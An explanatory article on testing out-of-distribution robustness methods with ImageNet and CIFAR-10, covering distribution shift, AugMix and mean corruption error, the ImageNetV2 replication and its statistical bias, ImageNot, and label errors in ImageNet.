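# Standard image classification benchmarks as tests of out-of-distribution robustness methods

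## Image benchmarks, distribution shift and robustness methods

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each class. Researchers train a neural network on labelled images, then measure the share of new images it classifies correctly. The new images normally come from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well a classifier performs when the camera, the weather, the country or the style of picture has changed since training but the classes have not. Research on OOD robustness relies heavily on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

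Researchers use the word "robustness" loosely. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, defines it as "the preservation of functionality under changing conditions" and lists calibration, adversarial examples and even interpretability among the topics researchers include under it. In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, it mostly means accuracy on changed images.

### ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10

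ImageNet is both a database and a benchmark drawn from it. In August 2014 the database held 14,197,122 images, sorted under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning. The benchmark uses 1,000 of those concepts, which the organisers of a yearly competition fixed so that everyone would compete on the same task. "Trained on ImageNet" usually refers to the 2012 edition of the benchmark, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, and the unambiguous name for that edition is ImageNet-1k.

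*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the dataset. They searched Flickr and other image search engines for each class's WordNet synonyms, then translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to get more varied results. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw the candidate images next to a definition of the class and marked the ones that showed it. Several workers voted on each image, and a class like "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat" would. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

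No class in the ImageNet list is a subcategory of another, and each image carries one label. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list has had 120 breeds ever since. An ImageNet score therefore partly measures how well a model distinguishes dog breeds.

The ImageNet classification benchmark has 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Because the organisers keep the test labels hidden, most papers develop and report on the validation set, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) also note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. "ImageNet test accuracy" therefore nearly always means accuracy on the validation set. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as right if the model's first choice matches the label, and top-5 accuracy counts it as right if any of the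 model's first five choices does.

CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, according to *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the distribution page run by Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's three creators. To keep the classes separate, "truck" covers only big trucks, "automobile" includes SUVs, and neither includes pickup trucks. A related dataset, CIFAR-100, has the same number of images in 100 classes.

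CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails collected by entering some 75,000 nouns into search engines. According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), CIFAR-10's creators chose keywords for each class, paid students to pick out clean examples, checked the picks and removed near-duplicates. The most common keyword behind the images in the "airplane" class is "stealth bomber". Tiny Images is no longer distributed because of the risk of sensitive content, according to the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* entry, but CIFAR-10 remains available.

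### What a standard test score estimates

The quantity of interest is the error a classifier $f$ would make on all the images it might ever receive from some source $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody can compute that, so researchers count mistakes on a finite test set $S$ instead:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is one minus the error rate. For 10,000 test images, Recht and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at no more than one percentage point either way.

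That precision depends on two conditions. First, the classifier must not depend on the test set, and researchers weaken this independence whenever they tune a model by watching its test score. Second, the images the classifier will be used on must come from $\mathcal{D}$, which is narrow for ImageNet-1k. It covers pictures that people had put on Flickr and similar sites by around 2010, that search engines returned for a list of nouns, and that Mechanical Turk workers then approved. The second condition is easy to break. When Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could and tested existing models on the new images, accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower.

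### Kinds of distribution shift

Write $p(x)$ for how often each possible image turns up, and $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that $y$ is the right label once the image is known. Their product $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ is the joint distribution $p(x,y)$. The usual assumption in classification, as Basart sets out, is that training and test examples are independent draws from a single joint distribution. Distribution shift means that the assumption fails:

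$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x,y)$$

Data from the training source are in-distribution (ID) and data from a different one are out-of-distribution. The two can differ in several ways.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of trucks in clear weather may be tested on photographs of trucks in fog. The correct label is still "truck", but the classifier may get it wrong because it learned the relation between image and label from training images, few of which showed fog.

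Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes, $p(y)$, while each class looks the same as before, so that $p(x\mid y)$ holds. Take a classifier that trained on equal numbers of deer and horses, and a blurry brown shape that turns up nine times as often in horse pictures as in deer pictures. With equal numbers, the probability of a horse is 90%. Now move the classifier to a forest camera where one animal in twenty is a horse. By Bayes' rule the same blur is a horse with probability

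$$\frac{0.05 \times 9}{0.05 \times 9 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 32\%$$

A classifier that still answers "horse, 90%" is now badly off, though no single image looks unusual.

The third kind involves a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Most photographs of ships contain water, so water alone predicts "ship" fairly well. An image can be split into an object $o$ and a background $b$. In a test set full of ships in dry dock and seabirds on water, $p(y\mid o)$ is the same as in training but $p(y\mid b)$ has changed, so a classifier that relied on the water fails. This can also count as covariate shift, because a person who saw the whole image would still give it the same label. It has a separate name because the failure has a specific cause and some methods target that cause.

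$p(y\mid x)$ can also change outright when two datasets define their classes differently. For example, CIFAR-10 excludes pickup trucks. If a second dataset labelled them "truck", a CIFAR-10 model would seem less robust than it is because of the difference in class definitions. A shifted test set, meaning a labelled test set that differs from the standard one in some known way, must therefore use compatible classes.

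### Standard training, pre-training and fine-tuning

Standard training picks the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it is largest for confident mistakes. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of images, computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss on that batch, makes the change and moves on to the next batch. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The whole procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Nothing in the objective favours the ship over the water, so the network can use any feature that lowers the average loss.

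Robustness papers usually measure a method's gain over a baseline that already uses some data augmentation. The "standard" models in *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), for instance, are trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images.

A network trained on ImageNet-1k outputs probabilities for 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, but most practical applications need a different set of classes. The usual solution is to replace the network's last layer with one that fits the new classes and continue training on the new images, generally in smaller steps. The first stage of training is called pre-training and the second is called fine-tuning. A variant that takes less compute trains only the new last layer. Pre-training doesn't require class labels, since some models train on images paired with captions from the web.

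Recht and colleagues point out that re-training an ImageNet model on another dataset explicitly adapts it to that dataset, so its score there no longer measures how the original model handles distribution shift. After a model is fine-tuned on pictures from one camera, for example, pictures from that camera are in-distribution, and testing robustness requires pictures from a second camera.

### Families of robustness methods

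A robustness method is a change to data, training or architecture intended to improve performance under distribution shift. Families of methods differ mainly in which of the three they change.

Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that should leave their labels correct, and trains the network on the altered copies. A careless colour change can make a label wrong by turning one species of bird into another, as Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate. Cutout blanks out a patch of the picture, CutMix fills the patch with part of another picture, and Mixup blends two pictures pixel by pixel. AutoAugment searches for the combination of alterations that performs best on the task. Stylized ImageNet adds versions of the photographs repainted in other artistic styles.

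Adversarial training also alters the images, but it looks for the worst alteration instead of a random one. For each image an algorithm searches for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the network then trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i\big)$$

The bound $\epsilon$ limits how much each pixel value can change. Basart gives 8/255 as the usual limit, since larger changes could alter what a person sees in the image. The inner search tends to make training about ten times slower.

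Other methods need training images from several domains, which are different sources of data for the same task, such as hospitals, camera locations or drawing styles. They also need a record of which domain each image came from. An invariance penalty is a loss term that grows when the network's features behave differently across domains, which pushes the network towards features that predict the label in the same way in every domain. Group reweighting divides the data into groups, such as ships on water and ships on land, and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, so the rare images of ships on land count for much more than their share of the data.

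Researchers can also keep the training procedure unchanged and pre-train on more images, or on images from more varied sources. They hope that fewer of the images the model is later used on will be unlike anything in the pre-training data.

Ensembles average the predicted probabilities of several networks, so that errors the networks do not share partly cancel. Weight averaging combines the networks' weights into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. It requires the original networks to be closely related, for example by being fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model.

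Test-time adaptation takes place once the model is in use, as unlabelled images from the new source arrive. A simple version recomputes the means and variances for rescaling the network's internal signals from these images. Another takes a few gradient steps to make the network's predictions on the new images more confident.

A few methods change the architecture instead. MaxBlur pooling, for example, blurs a network's feature maps before downsampling them. Researchers often combine several methods, from the same family or different ones.

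### AugMix, from training to a reported score

AugMix is a data augmentation method with an extra term in the loss. For every training image it does the following:

1. Build three chains of operations. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, translation or posterising (cutting down the number of colour levels), at a random strength.
2. Blend the three resulting images into one, $x_{\text{aug}}$, with random weights that add up to one.
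3. Blend that with the original: $x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$, where $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat the whole process, to get a second altered copy.

Long chains of operations soon ruin an image, so the method blends several short chains and then blends the original back in. This adds variety while keeping the result close to a recognisable photograph.

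The network then produces class probabilities for the original and for both copies, $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and training minimises

$$\ell(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of the three sets of probabilities from their mean $M$, and it is zero when all three predictions agree. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy. The label $y$ appears only in the first term, so the altered copies affect training only through the penalty on changes in the network's prediction.

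The shifted test set was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks had earlier built with Thomas Dietterich by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet images, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Training on those same corruptions would give a method an advantage, so Hendrycks and colleagues excluded contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout from AugMix's operations and used no noise or blur. To keep the comparison fair, they also removed the overlapping operations from AutoAugment.

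The score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For a corruption $c$, let $E_{c,s}$ be the model's error rate at severity $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

and mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet, a network from 2012, serves as a fixed yardstick. An mCE of 80 does not mean that the model gets 80% of the images wrong; it means that its errors run, on average, at 80% of AlexNet's rate. All the models below are ResNet-50s, a common mid-sized network.

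| Training method | Error on unaltered images (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment, overlapping operations removed | 22.8 | 72.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2 | 73.3 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 64.9 |

The reported drop in average corruption error, from 80.6 to 68.4, is for one architecture and one test set, compared with one version of standard training. Results varied by type of corruption. On motion blur, AugMix lowered the error from 84 to 66, but on pixelated images it reached 69, while the trimmed AutoAugment reached 57. Training length also matters in such a comparison, and Hendrycks and colleagues give 180 epochs for AugMix and AutoAugment but no figure for the standard model. AugMix also did slightly better on unaltered images, and a more accurate model may do better on corrupted ones for that reason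 alone. Effective robustness, the accuracy on a shifted test set beyond what standard accuracy predicts, is meant to separate this effect from other gains in robustness.

Error rates on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart, are by convention not divided by AlexNet's, so they are not comparable with the numbers in the table. AugMix reduced the error of a Wide ResNet from 26.9% with standard training to 11.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. A single random chain per image, with no blending or agreement term, reduced the error to 17.0%. Adding the agreement term reduced it to 14.7%, and blending without the agreement term gave 13.1%.

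## Why researchers test robustness on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Researchers test robustness methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 mostly for practical reasons. Hundreds of trained ImageNet models have published weights, so anyone with a new method can compare it with existing models without retraining them. Recht and colleagues tested at least 65 ImageNet models in their replication, and a later study of robustness covered 204. Many shifted test sets are also available. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, for example, contain newly collected pictures that share classes with ImageNet, so an ImageNet model can classify them without modification.

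Recht and colleagues also tested people on CIFAR-10 and found that average human accuracy was about the same on the original images as on the new images that were hardest for models. Without this comparison, a drop in models' accuracy could mean that the new images are blurry or ambiguous for everyone.

Training on CIFAR-10 also takes little compute. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) report that training their CIFAR-10 models from scratch takes 40 GPU-hours, compared with 800 for a dataset of ImageNet's size. Neither figure includes the runs they used to choose settings.

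Another advantage of these benchmarks is that well-tuned baselines already exist. If the standard model has a badly chosen learning rate or stops training too early, almost any change to the training procedure can appear to improve robustness. Salaudeen and Hardt note that the best ImageNet models have had more than a decade of tuning, while the same architectures did not readily train well on their own new dataset until they adjusted the settings. A two-point gain over a well-tuned ImageNet model is therefore less likely to come from fixing a weak baseline than the same gain on a new dataset. This only helps if the paper uses a well-tuned baseline.

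### From a benchmark gain to a general claim

A gain on ImageNet-C is interesting mainly if the method would also help elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, analyse this kind of step with validity theory, a framework from psychological testing for deciding when a test score supports a conclusion about the person who took the test. A score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and the broader the conclusion, the more assumptions it needs. Their own example is the inference from ImageNet scores to progress in image classification. For a robustness method, the argument would go like this:

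1. **Measurement:** the method beat standard training on a shifted version of ImageNet.
2. **Generalisation:** the test images are independent of the models, are independent draws from one source, and are numerous enough. The method would therefore also win on further images of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation:** the gain is similar on other relevant datasets and under other sensible metrics.
4. **Conceptualisation:** the classes, images and scoring rule capture what people mean by classifying images under changed conditions.
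5. **Conclusion:** the method makes image classifiers more robust in general.

For a hospital deciding whether to use the method, the score would also have to reflect the consequences of mistakes at that hospital, and the decision would have to be fair across groups of patients and have no harmful wider effects.

Critics who say ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are overused are disputing the premise that results on them generalise. That premise requires methods to be developed independently of the test images, and years of tuning on the same images weaken that independence.

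One objection to the extrapolation premise is that ImageNet's images are unusual. They come from the web, and annotators approved each one because it clearly showed a named object. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt argue that choosing images by looking at them favours stereotypical and overly simple examples of a class. They built a dataset called LAIONet by selecting images by caption alone, and found that models trained on ImageNet did much worse on it than on ImageNet.

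Methods may also work well only because they suit one dataset's quirks. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation because they improved ImageNet scores. Both turned out to be widely useful, but an ImageNet score alone could not have distinguished them from tricks that work only on ImageNet. When research concentrates on what Recht and colleagues called "a few key tasks", there is less evidence from other datasets to support extrapolation. Researchers also reuse the same test sets more, which weakens the generalisation premise.

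Wrong labels and images with several right answers are evidence against the conceptualisation premise. Top-5 accuracy was meant to compensate for images with several right answers, but Freiesleben and Zezulka show that it can give odd results. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan is scored as correct. A model that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier is scored as wrong, even if the picture shows a dog in a street.

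### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues collected new test images to check whether models had adapted to the original test sets through repeated use. For CIFAR-10, they drew the images from Tiny Images, the source of the original dataset, and matched the original mix of keywords within each class. Two of the researchers took the role of the students who had picked the original images, and the resulting test set contained 2,000 images.

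To build a new ImageNet test set, researchers searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidate images for one class, with instructions close to the original ones. Each grid included at least six images from the original validation set, and at least ten workers saw each grid. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it as showing its class. For every class, the researchers drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the distribution they had measured for the original images, and removed mislabelled images by hand. "ImageNetV2" usually refers to these 10,000 images.

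Every model did worse on the new images:

| Dataset | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
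| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error into three parts. Let $S$ be the original test set, $\mathcal{D}$ the source it came from, $S'$ the new test set and $\mathcal{D}'$ its source:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

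The adaptivity term is the effect of overuse, or how much tuning on $S$ has inflated the score. The distribution term comes from a real difference between the two sources, and the sampling term comes from chance in which new images were drawn. Chance cannot explain the ImageNet drops, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends no more than two points either way.

Separating the effects of test set reuse from those of a change of distribution requires results from many models. If a team tries a hundred variants of a network and keeps the one with the best test score, part of its lead comes from luck on those particular images and disappears on new ones. Recent models come at the end of the longest search, so if the test set has been overused, their accuracy should fall the most on new images, and older models should catch up with or overtake them.

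That did not happen. On ImageNet the best model fell to third place and the fourth-best rose to first, but AlexNet stayed 64th and ResNet-152 stayed 21st. A straight line fits the accuracies well on both datasets. Its slope is 1.11 on ImageNet and 1.69 on CIFAR-10, so each extra point on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one. (The better CIFAR-10 models do not look more robust on every scale. The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while cuda-convnet's roughly doubled.)

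Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came mostly from a change of distribution, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. They also tested one robustness method, standard adversarial training, on the new CIFAR-10 images. The adversarially trained model fell almost exactly on the line that the other models formed, so the training gave it no advantage on this shift.

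### Why the new ImageNet images were harder

Different selections from the same pool of Flickr candidates could produce quite different scores. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the pool, all with correct labels. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above it on the ten most frequently selected images in each class. On the matched set, accuracy had dropped by 11.8 points, so the choice of correctly labelled images alone changed accuracy by about 14 points between that set and the highest-scoring one.

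The matched set should have avoided this problem, because its selection frequencies were supposed to equal those of the original images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed why they did not. With about ten workers per image, a measured selection frequency is a noisy estimate of the true one. The Flickr pool contains many images that few people would pick, so a Flickr image that scores 75% probably has a true frequency below that. The original ImageNet images had already been selected for clarity, so the true frequency of one that scores 75% is probably higher. Pairing the two puts a harder image in the new test set, even though the measurement errors average to zero.

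Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. Suppose someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that came up heads each time. Those fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

A simplified model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies $s$ follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution on Flickr and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution, which leans towards higher values, in ImageNet. If $n$ workers rate each image, the matched images follow a mixture of the two:

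$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 4/14 of the mixture, or 29%, is still unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers it is 9%, and no finite number of workers removes it completely.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Stricter screening of workers probably explains part of why both averages were higher, but the bias also appears in the older data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original ratings per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

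"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" estimated how much of the average 11.7-point accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-v2 would remain if the two test sets had equal selection frequencies, meaning that annotators were equally likely to judge that an image matched its label. Using new ratings without further correction left 5.7 points. Correcting for the remaining noise with the jackknife, a standard statistical method, left 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies left 3.6 ± 1.5. The last figure depends on the fitted model, but even the crudest estimate attributes about half of the drop to the matching procedure. The drop was real, because models do lose accuracy on images that fewer people recognise, but the two test sets had been wrongly treated as equally recognisable.

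The correction also reduced the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Accuracy gains may therefore be no larger on the new images than on the original ones, but models that do better on the original images still do better on the new ones, which is evidence against serious overfitting.

The ImageNetV2 replication supports the generalisation premise, but it provides little evidence about extrapolation and does not show that a model's lead would hold on another task. The new images have the same classes as the original ImageNet images, come from the same website and went through nearly the same annotation process, and the models were already trained on ImageNet. If a network does well partly because Flickr photographers tend to put the dog in the middle of the picture, it would do just as well on ImageNetV2, but its advantage could disappear on images from a fixed camera in a forest.

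### ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot to see whether ImageNet's ranking of architectures would hold on a very different dataset. ImageNot also has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, but none of its classes, which include "cleats" and "batter," are in ImageNet, and no person checked any label. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. Salaudeen and Hardt used a language model to compare each caption with the dictionary definition of a class, and kept the images with the closest captions. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

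Researchers trained nine architectures, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers and ConvNeXt, from scratch on ImageNot. They knew how the models ranked on ImageNet and could have kept tuning until the same ranking appeared. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs per model in advance and widened the search only if a model failed to train.

The models ranked in the same order on both datasets. Accuracies were much lower, ranging from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, largely because the labels are noisy. But when Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset, the relative improvements on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 and a fitted slope of 1.01. The pattern also mostly held when they blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images.

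This is good evidence for extrapolation, and better than the replication could give, because the models had to learn new classes from new images. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly conclude from the wider literature that ImageNet's rankings of models are fairly trustworthy on other image classification benchmarks, but that its absolute accuracies are much less so.

A claim about a robustness method is usually that one ResNet-50 does a few points better than another under some shift, rather than a claim about absolute accuracy or the ranking of architectures. ImageNot compared architectures, not robustness methods, and those architectures spanned a decade of progress, with 28 points between the worst and best on ImageNet. An order with gaps that large is much easier to preserve than the order of ten augmentation methods on one architecture. Even in this study, when Salaudeen and Hardt trained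 the architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped. ImageNot's images also come from the web, so the result provides little evidence about X-rays or satellite images.

### Wrong and missing labels

ImageNet has more label errors than the organisers' own check suggested. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many of them to the workers' instructions, which were to judge a single proposed label and ignore other objects. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and a worker shown a terrier with the wrong breed's name may well accept it.

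Later researchers relabelled some or all of the 50,000 validation images. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study that estimated 5.83% of the labels were wrong, based on workers' reviews of images that an algorithm had flagged. In the relabelling efforts that *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews, estimates of the share of images with more than one valid label range from about 15% to over 21%. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an examination of models' remaining mistakes on images with several labels, which found that nearly half were valid alternative answers.

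The latest and most thorough attempt to re-annotate ImageNet's validation set is ReImageNet, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators, who could see suggestions from several AI models, went through every image, drew a box around each prominent object, and revised class definitions as problems came up. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake, and a reverse image search traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

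| What ReImageNet's annotators found | Images | Share of validation set |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, original label right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One ImageNet class, original label wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, original label not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the original labels (6,036) are wrong. 33.3% of images have several labels, a higher share than in any earlier effort, which Volkov and colleagues attribute to their initial attempt to label every visible object. They later limited the task to objects a person notices immediately, because the labels had come to depend on how hard each annotator looked.

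These counts aren't final either. Volkov and colleagues describe their verification as ongoing, and none of the annotators were wildlife experts. An earlier relabelling of 625 classes, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), found no valid class for about 5% of images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) rechecked 2,597 images that ReImageNet's annotators had left without a class and found that 962 did show one. They reused 655 images confirmed to show none of the classes to test OOD detection.

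Better labels change some comparisons between models. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the images that show at least one ImageNet class and accepted any valid label. This more lenient rule should raise every score. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, barely changed, from 91.3% to 91.4%. EVA-02 had probably learned ImageNet's labelling habits along with its classes, which raised its score under the old labels. EfficientNetV2 fell from third place to fifth, behind two models that learned from images paired with text. Label errors affect rankings less than absolute scores, but they can still change rankings when the models learned from different kinds of data. The effect is probably smaller for two ResNet-50s trained on the same labels.

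ImageNet-C consists of altered ImageNet validation images, so it inherits their labels and label errors. Other shifted test sets contain new images, and Volkov and colleagues estimated their label errors indirectly. They took the images on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, agreed, and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the given label. On ImageNet with corrected labels, both models gave the same wrong answer about 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the classes, so any excess over that rate on another test set should reflect wrong labels. The researchers estimated that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images and at least 2,861 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 are mislabeled.

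This assumes that the two models make joint mistakes no more often on shifted images than on ordinary ones. The assumption is doubtful for drawings and more doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose images that an existing network had misclassified. Some of the 433 label errors the method finds there may be mistakes that both models made.

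## Choosing test sets that differ from the training data

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images are unmodified. A synthetic shift is precisely defined and can be applied to any image. A natural shift is closer to what a classifier encounters in use, but usually several things change at once and not all of them are known. ImageNetV2 is a test set with a mild natural shift.

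| Test set | Size | What changes | What can spoil a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C | 75 altered copies of each standard test image | Image quality | Training augmentations that resemble the corruptions |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Photographs give way to paintings, toys and other renditions | Renditions in the pre-training data |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 images, 1,000 classes | Photographs give way to drawings | Wrong labels, duplicates |
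| ObjectNet | 50,000 images, 313 classes (113 shared with ImageNet) | Rotation, background, viewpoint | Several objects in one picture |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Only images that fooled two ResNet-50s remain | Comparison with a ResNet-50 |
| Waterbirds | 2 classes | Background stops matching the bird | Unequal class sizes |
| Spawrious | 152,064 generated images, 4 classes | Background goes with a different dog breed | Difficulty levels set by a standard model's scores |
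| WILDS | Varies by dataset | Hospital, camera location, year or region | Many unlisted differences at once |

When a test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, the score on ordinary images must come from the same classes. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of the images in ImageNet-R, which covers 200 classes. On ordinary images, its error is 7.9% across those 200 classes and 23.9% across all 1,000. Its error therefore rises by 56 percentage points on ImageNet-R, but using the 1,000-class figure would give a rise of only 40.

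### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) sorts the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Most have an obvious physical cause. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and frost forms when ice crystals cover a lens.

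Each corrupted image in ImageNet-C has a clean original with the same object, composition and label, so any difference in error between the two comes from the corruption. No natural test set allows such a controlled comparison. But ImageNet-C covers a narrow range of corruptions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it includes three types of noise and four types of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation. A model could do very well on ImageNet-C and still fail whenever a hand covers half the object.

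Hendrycks and Dietterich allow any training data and ordinary augmentation, but they discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They supply one extra corruption per group for further experiments. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

### Mean corruption error for two corruptions

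A corruption error (CE) is the sum of a model's error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, and mCE is the average of the CEs. The example below uses invented error rates and two corruptions instead of 15.

| Invented error rates (%) | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Gaussian noise | 60 | 70 | 80 | 92 | 98 | 400 |
| New model, Gaussian noise | 35 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 300 |
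| AlexNet, brightness | 45 | 47 | 50 | 53 | 55 | 250 |
| New model, brightness | 25 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 35 | 150 |

$$\mathrm{CE}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{300}{400} = 75\%, \qquad \mathrm{CE}_{\text{brightness}} = \frac{150}{250} = 60\%, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{75+60}{2} = 67.5\%$$

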